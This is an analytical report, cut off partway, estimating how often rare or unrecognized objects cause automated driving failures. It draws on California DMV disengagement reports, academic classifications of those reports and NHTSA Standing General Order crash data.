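# How Often Rare or Unrecognized Objects Cause Automated Driving Failures

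## What counts as a failure caused by a rare object

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task. The engineering body SAE grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5, and the term ADS covers Levels 3 to 5, which include robotaxis. At Level 2, driver assistance steers and controls speed, but a human must supervise. Automated driving fails when a vehicle hits something, stops in the road and stays there, or needs a person to take over.

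People often attribute the remaining failures in automated driving to objects the software has rarely encountered, such as a mattress on a freeway or an escaped horse. Testing this explanation requires knowing what share of all failures come from a rare object that the system did not detect or recognize, rather than from something more ordinary, such as a pedestrian missed in daylight or a wrong forecast of a cyclist's turn. No public dataset reports that share, so any estimate has to rest on indirect evidence and depends heavily on how "rare" and "failure" are defined.

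### From sensor return to braking

Engineers have traditionally built driving software as a chain of modules. *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)*, a report for the US Department of Transportation (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024), describes what each module does. Localization determines where the vehicle is. Perception finds the relevant moving and fixed objects near it, and prediction forecasts what they will do. Planning creates a collision-free and lawful driving plan, which control then executes.

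Suppose a pedestrian steps off the curb 45 meters ahead of a car traveling at 50 km/h (the figures are invented). Localization has already matched the sensor data to a stored map to find the car's position in its lane. Lidar pulses reflect off the pedestrian and produce a cluster of points, the cameras record a patch of pixels, and the radar measures speed. Perception merges these into a single object with a class, position, size and velocity, and tracks it from frame to frame. Prediction generates the object's likely paths over the next several seconds, one of which crosses the car's lane. Planning generates a trajectory that stops the car before the crossing point, and control turns that trajectory into brake commands.

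The car covers about 14 meters a second and needs roughly 16 meters to stop under firm braking. A system that detects the pedestrian two seconds late has no margin left, so late detection counts as a recognition failure, as does a missed detection.

Perception errors also carry through to prediction and planning. If perception labels a pedestrian as a pole, prediction forecasts no movement and planning holds the speed. The forecast and the plan are wrong only because the label was, so this counts as a recognition failure. However, Liu and Feng (2024) point out in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* that one misclassified frame may be harmless, while a run of them is dangerous.

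Assigning failures to causes in this way is easiest when a system has separate modules, but the industry has been moving away from that design. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the alternative, in which a single model turns raw sensor data into steering and acceleration commands. Developers train the whole model together, using errors in the final output to adjust every layer. The paper's main example is version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which in 2024 replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules with a single neural network. In its supervised form, Full Self-Driving is a Level 2 driver-assistance system. According to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Wayve and Waabi are developing systems of the same type.

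The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls the term "end-to-end" overloaded and describes systems that keep separate internal stages but couple them around the final driving behavior. Waymo's robotaxi software falls between modular and end-to-end designs. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes training signals that run through the whole model, alongside explicit representations of objects and road elements that the company keeps for checking the output.

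Those explicit objects matter for counting causes because an engineer can check after a crash whether the pedestrian was on the software's list. Without such a list, failing to see the pedestrian and failing to react can look the same from outside. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Waymo similarly complains that decisions in fully end-to-end systems are hard to understand. Waymo is not neutral, since the standards it favors also favor its head start, as Axios noted, but the difficulty of tracing a decision is real.

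### Three meanings of "rare"

An object can be rare because it is an unfamiliar kind of thing, a familiar kind with an unusual appearance, or an ordinary thing in an unusual setting.

*CODA* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a dataset of 1,500 difficult road scenes, separates the first two meanings. A dog in the road belongs to a class that standard detectors never learned, while an odd-looking cyclist is a new instance of a class they did learn. *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the third meaning with a tree that a storm has thrown across a city street. ("Corner case" is the field's usual term for an unexpected or unknown driving situation.) These categories can overlap. Breitenstein and colleagues put a person with a wheeled walker in the same category as a bear in a residential street, but that person could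 also be called a pedestrian with an unusual appearance.

Rarity also depends on whether one measures it by what drivers see or by what a dataset labels. More than 90 percent of the nearly 6,000 objects in CODA belong to "novel" classes, but traffic cones and barriers make up the majority of its corner cases. Traffic cones are familiar to drivers, but they count as novel in CODA because the dataset that Li and colleagues used as their reference has no class for them.

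Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, build this dependence into the definition. They define a corner case as a new observation x with label y for which P(x, y) ≈ 0, where P is the distribution of the system's own training data. They object that older, example-based lists can contradict practice: one such list treats a traffic jam as an anomaly, although the Level 3 systems of BMW and Daimler operate only in traffic jams. Under this definition, an object stops being a corner case once developers add examples of it to the training data, so a horse may be a corner case for one software version but not the next. Schmidt and colleagues also note that a known object in an odd place behaves like an unknown one, and so counts as a corner case, only if the model's recognition depends on location.

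This is the clearest definition, but outsiders can rarely apply it because they do not have the training data. A crash report contains only a word for the object ("tire", "trailer") and perhaps a sentence of context. The practical substitute is to call an object rare if its kind, appearance or setting seldom occurs in training or on the road, and to accept that some borderline cases will be disputed. Weather is the hardest of these. Schmidt and colleagues treat fog as a shift in the whole sensor input while the objects in it stay familiar. If every pedestrian in rain or darkness counted as a familiar object in an unusual setting, the rare category would include much of ordinary driving.

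### Four outcomes

Any of these kinds of rarity can lead to a missed object, a wrong classification, a wrong trajectory, or an unsafe plan. These four outcomes correspond to error types in a classification that Khan and colleagues review. The examples here are invented.

| Outcome | Example | Why the object is rare | Rare-object recognition failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not detected | A roll of dark carpet lies across a freeway lane. The software registers empty road. | Unfamiliar kind | Yes |
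| Wrongly classified | A man carries a door across the street. The software labels him a road sign and expects no movement. | Unusual appearance | Yes |
| Recognized but wrongly predicted | A loose horse stands on the median. The software labels it an animal and forecasts that it will stay put, and it bolts. | Unfamiliar kind | No: prediction error |
| Recognized but wrongly acted on | A car lies on its roof in the right lane. The software registers a stationary car, pulls up behind it and blocks the ambulance. | Unusual setting | No: planning error |

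Loose use of the term "rare object" is most misleading in the last two rows. Better detection would not have changed what happened with the horse or the overturned car, so neither event belongs in the rare count, even though both objects are rare and a news story would probably say the software met something it did not recognize. The first two outcomes also happen with common objects in common conditions, such as a utility pole in daylight, and those misses do not belong in the rare count either.

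### Which failures go in the denominator

The share of failures caused by rare objects is the number of failures to recognize a rare object divided by the number of all failures. The total includes missed ordinary objects, prediction and planning errors, and faults in localization, control and hardware. This definition doesn't specify what kind of event counts as a failure, and each choice gives a different share.

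The largest counts come from disengagements, which are switches from automated to manual driving during testing. Most involve no harm. Khan and colleagues found that human drivers started 86 percent of the disengagements in the California reports for 2022 and 2023, sometimes out of caution. Disengagement counts therefore partly reflect which situations make test drivers nervous.

Counting all crashes creates the opposite problem, because many of them reveal little about how well the automated vehicle recognizes objects. *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California*, a study of crashes from September 2014 to March 2017, found that the most frequent type was a conventional vehicle running into the back of an automated one. Those were early test vehicles, so the proportions may not hold today, but the choice of which crashes to count still changes the share attributed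 to rare objects, even when the software is the same. In a hypothetical set of 100 crashes, another driver hits the automated vehicle in 60, and the automated vehicle hits something in the other 40. If three of the 40 began with an unrecognized rare object, the share is 3 percent of all crashes and 7.5 percent of the crashes in which the automated vehicle hit something. If ten of the 100 crashes injured someone and one of those ten involved a rare object, the share among injury crashes is 10 percent.

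Injury crashes are the closest measure to what most people care about, but counting them gives more weight to objects that are more harmful to hit. Hitting a carpet roll may damage only the bumper, so it would be counted less often than hitting a pedestrian, even if the system failed to detect both equally often.

These crash counts exclude stalls, in which a vehicle stops in the road and cannot continue without outside help. Stalls are also relevant because automated vehicles are generally programmed to stop when uncertain, as Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025). A cautious system may therefore stop and block a lane when it encounters a strange object, where a less cautious one would have crashed. If so, crash counts alone understate how often rare objects make the software fail, though relying only on stalls would probably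 overstate the danger.

### Exposure and failure rate

Whatever the denominator, the share has the same form:

share = (rare encounters × failure rate per rare encounter) / (all failures)

The failure rate here counts recognition failures of the chosen type, so for a share of crashes it is the chance that an encounter ends in a crash because the system missed or misread the object. An illustrative example, with made-up numbers:

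| Source of failure | Encounters | Failure rate | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary objects, recognition | 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |
| Rare objects, recognition | 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 |
| Prediction and planning errors | | | 2 |

Rare objects' share of the failures is 0.1 / 3.1, or about 3 percent, even though the system is 100 times as likely to fail on a rare object as on an ordinary one. Someone who tested the software object by object would correctly conclude that rare objects are its main weakness, but would find very few failures caused by them when sorting its failures by cause.

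For rare objects to account for half of the failures in this example, their failure rate would have to rise thirtyfold, to 3 in 1,000. But their share can also rise without the system getting any worse at rare objects, if developers fix the common problems first. If the other two sources of failure fell to a tenth of their current level, the total would drop from 3.1 to 0.4, and rare objects would make up 25 percent of it.

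### The "long tail" claim

This report tests the claim that rare cases are the main remaining obstacle to automated driving. Developers usually call these cases the long tail, after the thin end of a probability distribution. In January 2026 NVIDIA (2026), which sells chips and software for automated vehicles, said that rare, complex scenarios "remain some of the toughest challenges". When it released a later driving model, it said the hardest problems "aren't the everyday scenarios". CleanTechnica's *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?* (2026) quotes Elon Musk as saying, also in January, that safe unsupervised driving needs roughly 10 billion miles of training data because "Reality has a super long tail of complexity." Tesla's supervised fleet, which uses Level 2 driver assistance, has since reached that mileage, but Electrek observed that this did not mean Level 4 was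 about to follow.

Liu and Feng wrote in June 2024 that automated vehicles struggle with many rare safety-critical events, but that people use the phrase "long-tail challenge" loosely, without a formal definition. They proposed the term "curse of rarity" instead, to describe how the rarity of these events makes learning harder. A neural network learns by estimating, from batches of data, in which direction to adjust its parameters. If only a fraction p of the data carries information about the dangerous events, then under simplifying assumptions the variance of that estimate is at least 1/p times what it would be if it used only the informative data. For example, if one sample in a thousand is informative, the variance is at least 1,000 times as large.

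The curse of rarity is a good reason to expect a high failure rate per rare encounter. But calculating the share of failures caused by rare objects also requires the number of such encounters, which the argument doesn't estimate. The argument also isn't specific to recognition. Liu and Feng apply it to perception, prediction and decision-making, and their examples of a rare dangerous event include misjudging a pedestrian's movement as well as misidentifying an object.

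So a rare situation need not contain an unrecognized object. To build *WOD-E2E*, Waymo's collection of long-tail driving scenes, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran an automatic filter over 6.4 million miles of driving logs, which kept 0.1 percent; human reviewers then cut this to about 0.03 percent. They sorted the scenes into 11 types. One type, foreign object debris, is defined by rare objects such as animals or furniture, and a hand-picked group also draws on a search for unusual objects. Most of the others cover situations such as construction zones, cut-ins, awkward intersections and cyclists who lose control. Debris is among the three largest groups, so rare objects are a substantial part of this collection, but the figures describe situations that Waymo chose to collect and don't measure how often its software failed in them.

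Waymo's example of a burning vehicle shows how fine the distinction between recognition and planning failures can be. The company notes that the lane beside the fire may be clear, but the right response may still be to turn around or take another route. Software that labels the object "vehicle" but misses the fire has failed at recognition, because it got one of the object's properties wrong, whereas driving past after detecting the fire is a planning error.

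The San Francisco power cut of December 2025 was rare in its scale, darkening nearly a third of the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dead traffic signals that day, treating them as four-way stops as designed. The software recognized the dark signals, but cars sometimes asked for a confirmation check before proceeding. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

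## What California's disengagement reports say

California has probably the largest public record of automated driving failures. From 2014 until the rules changed in 2026, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required companies testing automated vehicles on its roads to report their disengagements every year. Each report includes a written reason for the switch to manual driving, so in principle a reader could count how often the reason was an unrecognized object.

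### What the form recorded

Each entry identified the company, the vehicle and the date. Other fields recorded the type of road, whether a driver was present, and who or what started the disengagement (the automated system, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger). Companies described the cause in a free-text field. The DMV offered no set list of causes, as Khan and colleagues explain, so some companies wrote several sentences and others only a phrase.

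A few of these descriptions are clear. In 2016 Nissan reported that its car "didn't see the lead vehicle", which is a failure to detect an ordinary object. *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?*, a study of the early reports by Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, reprints that entry. Other descriptions are too vague to classify. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (Ward, 2024) quotes one from the 2023 reports in which a driver took over because the vehicle was too close to the edge of its lane. The root cause is listed as "object, lane detection or other issue."

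Companies also helped decide which events to report. Waymo says in its *Disengagement Report* (2016) that its cars switched out of automated mode many thousands of times a year, mostly for routine reasons. It reported 124 of those events. After a driver takes over, Waymo's engineers simulate what the car would have done if left alone, and they can run thousands of versions with different speeds and timing. According to Khan and colleagues, Waymo leaves out disengagements where the simulation shows that nothing bad would have happened. The events it reports are therefore often predicted failures that never took place. Other companies set their own thresholds, so equal counts from two companies may describe very different events.

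### The federal study of 2022 and 2023

Khan and colleagues did the most detailed analysis, for the US Department of Transportation. They examined all 14,778 reports for 2022 and 2023 and found that companies often reused the same wording. The reports contained only 238 distinct descriptions in 2022 and 304 in 2023, together equal to about 4 percent of the number of reports. The researchers read each distinct description, assigned it a cause, and counted how many reports used it.

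Their scheme, which they modeled on an older typology of human crash causes, has seven categories. Five cover the steps from localization to control, one called "system" covers hardware and software faults, and the last covers causes outside the automated system, such as another driver's illegal maneuver. The categories are divided into 38 more specific attributes.

| Category | 2022 reports | 2023 reports | Share of both years |
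|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 1,534 (19%) | 1,980 (31%) | 24% |
| Planning | 2,345 (29%) | 546 (8%) | 21% |
| Perception | 1,694 (21%) | 832 (13%) | 17% |
| *of which "inaccurate object detection"* | 1,351 (17%) | 333 (5%) | 12% |
| System | 954 (12%) | 1,580 (24%) | 17% |
| Control | 588 (7%) | 1,096 (17%) | 11% |
| Localization | 894 (11%) | 372 (6%) | 9% |
| Outside the automated system | 142 (2%) | 60 (1%) | 1% |

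The percentages leave out reports with an unknown cause. (The last column gives the published shares. The yearly counts for planning actually add up to just under 20 percent, a small inconsistency in the study.)

Ten of the 38 attributes belong to perception. Most of these concern lanes, road lines, intersections, signs and signals, and two concern objects. One of the two, "inaccurate car detection", accounted for only 22 reports in 2022. The other, "inaccurate object detection", is the relevant one here. At 12 percent, it is the second most common attribute in the study, after wrong estimates of what other road users would do.

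At face value, trouble detecting objects accounts for about one disengagement in eight, while prediction and planning together account for almost half. That is some evidence against the view that unrecognized things are the main problem. It is much weaker evidence about rare objects, because the label doesn't name the object, which could have been a parked truck, a traffic cone or a sofa. The label also doesn't distinguish objects the software missed from objects it detected that weren't there. Khan and colleagues caution that their attributes generally describe what the system did poorly, not the root cause. They suggest that future reports should distinguish detection errors on moving obstacles from those on static ones.

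Rare objects could have been involved in anywhere from none to all of those detection problems, which would put their share between zero and 12 percent. The share could also be higher than 12 percent, because a test driver who saw only the wrong forecast caused by a misclassified object might well have blamed prediction.

Two other attributes, "obstacle in path" and "construction zone", seem more relevant. For 2022, Khan and colleagues count 21 "obstacle in path" reports and at most 22 "construction zone" reports out of 8,151. In 2023, each attribute had at most 27 out of 6,466. "Obstacle in path" therefore accounts for at most 48 reports over both years, or about 0.3 percent. However, the study classifies both attributes as causes outside the automated system. An "obstacle in path" report shows that something was in the way, but the software may have recognized it. A car that stopped correctly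 for a fallen branch and then needed its driver to steer around it could be counted together with a car that never detected the branch.

### How a few companies shape the totals

Apple filed 73 percent of the 2022 reports (5,982) and 49 percent of the 2023 reports (3,194). Any share calculated from the pooled reports therefore largely reflects Apple's test program and how its staff filled in the form.

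The effect is largest for prediction, the study's leading cause of disengagements. Khan and colleagues attribute 25 percent of Apple's 2022 reports and 60 percent of its 2023 reports to prediction, or roughly 3,400 of the 3,514 prediction reports in the two years. Prediction accounts for only about 2 percent of disengagements among all the other companies combined, so it ranks first almost entirely because of Apple's reports.

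Ward found the same repetition in a separate analysis of the 2023 reports. He reduced 6,584 reports to 312 unique descriptions and used software to group them by topic. More than half of the reports fell into a single group. Within it, he attributed 1,926 reports to wrong predictions that led to an unsatisfactory motion plan, and concluded that the technology still needs a lot of improvement. He does not say which company wrote them, but the number is very close to the roughly 1,900 prediction reports that Apple's share implies for that year. Ward's list of the 30 most common words in the descriptions includes "pedal", "velocity" and "module", but no word for an animal, a pedestrian or debris.

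aiMotive, a developer of driving software, filed most of the perception reports in 2023. Khan and colleagues classified 85 percent of its 708 reports that year under perception, which is about 600 of the 832 perception reports.

Waymo's much smaller filings also changed. Perception accounted for 45 percent of its 163 reports in 2022 and 25 percent of its 212 reports in 2023. The number of perception reports fell from about 73 to about 53, possibly because Waymo's perception improved. But Khan and colleagues noticed that some companies had changed the prompts their test drivers used to describe events, and they list changes in wording, software and driving exposure as possible reasons for shifts between the years. Such changes could also explain the fall in "inaccurate object detection" from 17 to 5 percent across all companies.

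Counting each distinct description once removes the repetition, but it can't give the share either, because it ignores how often each thing happened. It also changes the ranking, putting planning first in 2022 (29 percent) and control first in 2023 (28 percent). Control rose mainly because Bosch, which was new to the 2023 reports, wrote 137 of that year's 304 distinct descriptions and mostly blamed control. Causes outside the automated system made up under 2 percent of the 2022 reports but almost 18 percent of the distinct descriptions, as one would expect if test drivers wrote something specific about unusual events and used a stock sentence for routine ones.

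Khan and colleagues also tested whether a language model could sort the descriptions into categories. They gave Google's Gemini Pro each 2023 description and the 40 most similar descriptions from 2022, labeled with the categories people had assigned. The model's categories matched those of the human reviewers on 95 percent of the 2023 reports. When each distinct description counted only once, agreement fell to 74 percent, or 78 percent with 80 examples. The difference comes from the stock sentences, because classifying one correctly can count as hundreds of correct reports. With the same method, a much smaller model, phi-2, matched the reviewers on 79 percent of reports and 60 percent of distinct descriptions. The better of two older text classifiers matched them on 53 and 49 percent.

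These figures measure agreement with human labels, which may be wrong. In a variant of the test that also gave the models worked-out root causes, both models tended to confuse planning and prediction with control or with the behavior of other road users. Khan and colleagues suspect that the categories overlap too much or that the human reviewers applied them inconsistently. Language models could make future reports easier to sort, but they can't identify an object that the test driver never mentioned.

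### What earlier studies found

Other researchers had already sorted California's reports by cause, and their results for perception range from 10 to 44 percent.

The highest figure comes from Banerjee and colleagues, whose 2018 paper covers 5,328 disengagements between September 2014 and November 2016. They attribute about 44 percent to perception, 20 percent to planning and control, and 34 percent to computer hardware and software. Their perception category is very broad, covering traffic lights, lane markings, potholes, rain and sun glare, as well as undetected construction zones, cyclists, pedestrians and emergency vehicles. The paper files Waymo's stock phrase "recklessly behaving road user" under "environment", a label for sudden outside changes, although the software may have seen that road user clearly. Its breakdown of causes by manufacturer omits Bosch and Mercedes-Benz, which together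 reported 64 percent of the disengagements.

Boggs, Arvin and Khattak (2020), in *Exploring the who, what, when, where, and why of automated vehicle disengagements*, started with 159,840 disengagements from September 2014 to November 2018. According to Khan and colleagues, the researchers dropped about 147,000 of these because two companies had described all their human-initiated disengagements in the same words. They also removed planned tests and events with no identifiable cause, among others. That left 5,731, less than 4 percent of the original total. Planning accounted for 35 percent of them, hardware and software for 26 percent, perception for 21 percent, "environment and other road users" for 12 percent and control for 7 percent. The "environment and other road users" category includes road debris, but in the same entry as rough road surfaces, and it also covers weather, construction,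 blocked lanes and emergency vehicles.

*Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (Fu, Seemann and colleagues, 2024) studies more than 2,500 disengagements from 2021. It separates faults, where something breaks or crashes, from insufficiencies, where everything works as built but isn't good enough, such as a detector that misses a pedestrian in the rain. Insufficiencies caused 69 percent of the disengagements and faults 14 percent; the rest were unclear or out of scope. The paper also defines 16 types of insufficiency, with separate types for a missed object, a "ghost" object that isn't there and a wrongly classified object.

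The California results are published only for four broad groups. Half of the insufficiencies concern the "world model", which combines the three types of object error with localization errors, outdated maps and wrong forecasts. Another 43 percent concern the motion plan. The only counts for individual types come from a simulation in which three driving programs ran through the same scenes and had 42 insufficiencies: 23 missed objects, four ghosts, two wrong classifications and 13 others. These counts can't replace the missing California ones. The scenes contained ordinary traffic in clear weather, so the missed objects were mostly ordinary ones, and 17 of the 23 misses came from openpilot, a driver-assistance (Level 2) program that relied on a camera alone.

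*Trends in Autonomous Vehicle Performance* (Kohanpour, Davoodi and Shaaban, 2025) has the largest dataset, with 39,273 disengagements from 2018 to 2022. It attributes 10 percent to perception and 17 percent to planning. But its largest category, at 39 percent, is "operator takeover", which records that the driver took over but not why. Without that category, perception rises to 16 percent and planning to 28 percent. Toyota's research institute, Apple and Mercedes-Benz filed 61 percent of these disengagements. Waymo filed under 3 percent, although it drove well over half of the miles by the study's count.

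| Study | Years of driving | Disengagements classified | Perception | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banerjee and colleagues | 2014–2016 | 5,328 | 44% | 20%, including control |
| Boggs and colleagues | 2014–2018 | 5,731 | 21% | 35% |
| Kohanpour and colleagues | 2018–2022 | 39,273 | 10% | 17% |
| Khan and colleagues | 2022–2023 | 14,617 | 17% | 21% |

Except in the oldest study, which used a broad definition, perception accounts for between a tenth and about a fifth of disengagements, and planning always accounts for more. This agreement is useful evidence, but weaker than it seems, because the studies cover overlapping years, rely on a handful of companies that filed most of the reports, and separate perception from other causes in different ways. Their results can't be read as a trend over time.

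### Waymo's count of road debris

One old filing does have a category for something close to a rare object. In its report for the year to November 2016, Waymo sorted its 124 disengagements into nine causes:

| Cause given by Waymo | Disengagements |
|---|---|
| Software discrepancy | 51 |
| Unwanted maneuver of the vehicle | 30 |
| Perception discrepancy | 20 |
| Recklessly behaving road user | 10 |
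| Incorrect prediction of other traffic | 6 |
| Construction zone | 2 |
| Emergency vehicle | 2 |
| Debris in the roadway | 2 |
| Weather | 1 |

Debris accounts for 1.6 percent of the disengagements. Debris, construction zones and emergency vehicles, the unusual things on the road, together account for six disengagements, or about 5 percent. The DMV's rule at the time included weather, construction and emergencies among its examples of causes, and Waymo remarked that such causes were infrequent in its experience.

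This is the best direct count in the California reports, but it is a poor estimate of the rare-object share. As with "obstacle in path", Waymo doesn't say whether the software failed to detect the debris or the driver preferred to steer around it. Some of the 20 perception discrepancies may also have involved strange objects. If all of them did, and the software also missed the debris, the share would be 22 of 124, or 18 percent. With only two debris events, one more or one fewer would change the debris figure by half. These cars also drove mostly on suburban streets around Mountain View, with software that is now a decade old.

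### Why California stopped collecting the reports

Waymo (2017) presented a drop in its disengagement rate, from 0.8 to 0.2 per thousand miles, as one indication of progress. But in its filing for the same period, the company stressed that the goal of testing was to gather data safely, not to minimize disengagements. Two years later, Waymo (2019) argued that safe improvement depends on a wider range of data than disengagements. That objection is reasonable, because a company that tells its test drivers to take over at the slightest doubt looks worse on this measure than one that tells them to wait.

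The main argument for keeping the reports was openness. John Simpson of the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog called them the only way for the public to learn what companies were doing on public roads. The group also cited Waymo's 2016 filing as evidence that its cars had trouble with construction zones and with perceiving their surroundings. The filing lists both problems, but construction zones accounted for only two events in more than 600,000 miles. *Could Disengagement Reports Indicate Evolution of Autonomous Vehicles?* (2025), a review, finds that disengagements have declined even as test mileage has grown, which may reflect better technology. It also concludes that inconsistent reporting makes the counts an unreliable measure of progress, and it calls for a common standard.

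The DMV released the last set of reports, covering the 12 months to November 2025, in February 2026 with an announcement titled *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026). The announcement includes no breakdown by cause, and the federal study's figures for 2023 appear to be the latest detailed count. In the announcement, the DMV also warns that the reports are not meant for comparing companies. The reports leave out driving under a deployment permit, the permit for commercial service, so they cover a smaller share of a company's driving as it moves from testing to carrying the public.

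The DMV adopted new rules on April 28, 2026, and they took effect in stages. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the department writes that it removed disengagement reporting because "it did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies and other commenters had asked for a narrower measure to avoid the burden of reporting routine events unrelated to safety. The department agreed, and describes the old requirement as covering any deactivation of automated mode, including precautionary ones. In its 2016 filing, Waymo quotes an earlier DMV statement that says nearly the opposite, that the definition was meant to keep companies from reporting every routine disengagement. The department's conflicting descriptions may help explain why companies applied the rule differently.

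Several measures replace the old count. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists system failures, immobilizations (stalls) and hard braking, along with mileage and expanded collision reports. Police can also issue notices when an automated vehicle breaks a traffic law. Under the DMV's February proposal, a hard-braking event counts if the vehicle slows by at least 3 meters per second, braking harder than 5 meters per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more.

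The new measures define events more tightly than the old one did, which should make companies easier to compare. They may not provide much more information about causes, because neither of the DMV's 2026 announcements mentions a standard list of causes or a field for the object involved.

If companies read the definition of a system failure narrowly, the count of system failures will leave out most failures to recognize an object. The definition covers a malfunction or degradation that keeps the automated system from reliably doing its part of the driving, and companies must report a failure only when a test driver takes over in response. Software that has never learned what a mattress looks like has what Fu and colleagues call an insufficiency, which is not a malfunction in the usual sense. Insufficiencies caused about five times as many of the 2021 disengagements as faults did. Hard-braking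 reports should include some cases where the software detected an object late, along with false alarms over objects that weren't there. But software that never detects an object won't brake for it, so a complete miss may appear in the new data only if the vehicle hits something.

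## What federal crash reports show about the objects struck

When an automated vehicle fails to detect an object and hits it, the crash may enter a federal database. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, began collecting crash reports in 2021 under its Standing General Order, which now names 106 companies that must report certain crashes. Unlike California's disengagement form, the federal form has a field for what the vehicle hit. Researchers can use this field to count collisions with unusual objects and put rough limits on the share of crashes that involve rare objects.

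### Which crashes companies must report

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) defines a crash as an impact with another road user or with property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. A car that drives over a strip of carpet and damages nothing has not crashed under this definition, even if its software failed to detect the carpet.

Companies must report a crash if the automated system was engaged at any point from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. Without this rule, a company could leave out a crash because its test driver took over a second before impact. The rule also covers some crashes that happened under human control, since the driver may have been steering for most of those 30 seconds.

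Until June 2025, NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023) required companies to report every ADS crash, however slight the damage. The third amendment, which took effect on June 16, 2025, changed the damage threshold. It gives companies five days to report a crash that involves a death, a trip to the hospital, an air bag deployment, a tow-away, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For example, after a Waymo vehicle struck a child near an elementary school on January 23, 2026, the company told NHTSA the same day and filed its formal report on January 28.

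Less serious crashes go into a monthly report, generally only if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. This threshold doesn't apply if the automated vehicle was the only vehicle involved, or if it struck another vehicle or an object. The data may therefore leave out a crash in which a driver backs gently into a waiting robotaxi, but they still include one in which a robotaxi clips a gate. Collisions with objects should make up a larger share of reports after June 2025 even if the driving hasn't changed, so shares from before and after that date are not comparable.

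The order also covers crashes involving driver assistance (Level 2), but only the more severe ones. Manufacturers may never learn of a crash in a privately owned car with such a system, according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. The figures below exclude Level 2.

### What a report contains

NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025) lists the 137 data fields in use before the order's third amendment. One field, "Crash With", has 16 possible values, including several types of vehicle, "Pole / Tree", "Other Fixed Object" and "Animal". It has no value for debris, so a mattress on a freeway would probably go under "Other, see Narrative".

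The reports have no field for the software function that failed. Companies don't have to record whether the vehicle detected the object, how it classified the object or how it predicted the object would move. Any such information would be in the narrative, a free-text account of up to 4,000 characters that the company writes. The third amendment reduced the number of fields, and NHTSA's description of the current files mentions no field for the cause.

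### Most crashes begin with someone else hitting the automated vehicle

*Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) covers 1,493 crashes between July 2021 and June 2025. A team of NHTSA analysts read the narratives and assigned each crash a type. All but 56 of the crashes involved light vehicles; the rest involved trucks, shuttles and four Level 3 prototypes.

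A crash type describes the geometry of a crash, such as one vehicle running into the back of another. It doesn't state a cause. The 1,437 light-vehicle crashes break down as follows:

| Crash type | Crashes | Share | How often another vehicle hit the automated one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 446 | 31% | 97% |
| Sideswipe, same direction | 303 | 21% | 94% |
| Backing and miscellaneous | 287 | 20% | 95% of the 201 backing crashes |
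| Forward impact | 144 | 10% | Does not apply |
| All other types | 257 | 18% | Not given |

The automated vehicle was standing still in about 60 percent of the crashes that happened with the system engaged. Many of the sideswipes were unrelated to what its software recognized. Of the driverless cases in which another vehicle hit the automated one, 24 percent happened during a passenger pickup. *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)* (Espeland, 2026), a second NHTSA presentation on the same crashes, quotes two reports in which a passenger opened a door into the path of a passing car.

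The same pattern appeared in the earliest reports. NHTSA's *Summary Report* (2022) covered the first 130 crashes reported under the order. Of these, 108 were collisions with another vehicle, and the automated vehicles were most often damaged at the rear. The fleet has changed a great deal since then, with driverless vehicles' share of light-vehicle crashes rising from 5 percent in the second half of 2021 to 89 percent in the first half of 2025.

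Some totals in Wiacek's slides are inconsistent. The rear-end table gives a total of 446 crashes, but its entries sum to 447. One chart of sideswipes in which another vehicle hit the automated one is labeled 272 crashes, but the accompanying table has 263. These differences are too small to affect the results here.

### How large the rare-object share could be

A collision with a rare object is most likely to appear under "forward impact", which covers vehicles that hit something ahead of them other than moving traffic. Of the 144 forward impacts, 111 involved what the analysts coded as "stationary object/other", 21 a pedestrian or an animal, and 12 a parked vehicle.

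To use these figures, one first has to set aside the crashes in which a human was driving at the moment of impact. That leaves 1,305 crashes, 1,033 of them without a safety driver and 272 with one. In 102 of the 1,305, the automated vehicle ran into a stationary or other object:

102 / 1,305 = 7.8 percent

A narrower denominator counts only crashes in which the slides identify the automated vehicle as the one that did the striking. There were 6 such rear-end crashes, 9 sideswipes, 6 backing crashes and 127 forward impacts, or 148 in all:

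102 / 148 = 69 percent

The higher figure is inflated because the slides don't show which vehicle hit the other in the remaining crash types, such as head-on and turning crashes. These types account for 218 crashes with the system engaged. If the automated vehicle hit the other vehicle in all 218, the 69 percent would fall to 28 percent.

Neither figure is the share of crashes caused by rare or unrecognized objects. Many of the 102 objects were ordinary, such as gates. Some may have moved into the vehicle's path too late for any driver to react, as when another car's wheels throw up a piece of metal. A vehicle can also hit an object it has recognized, because it misjudged a clearance or predicted that a gate would stay open.

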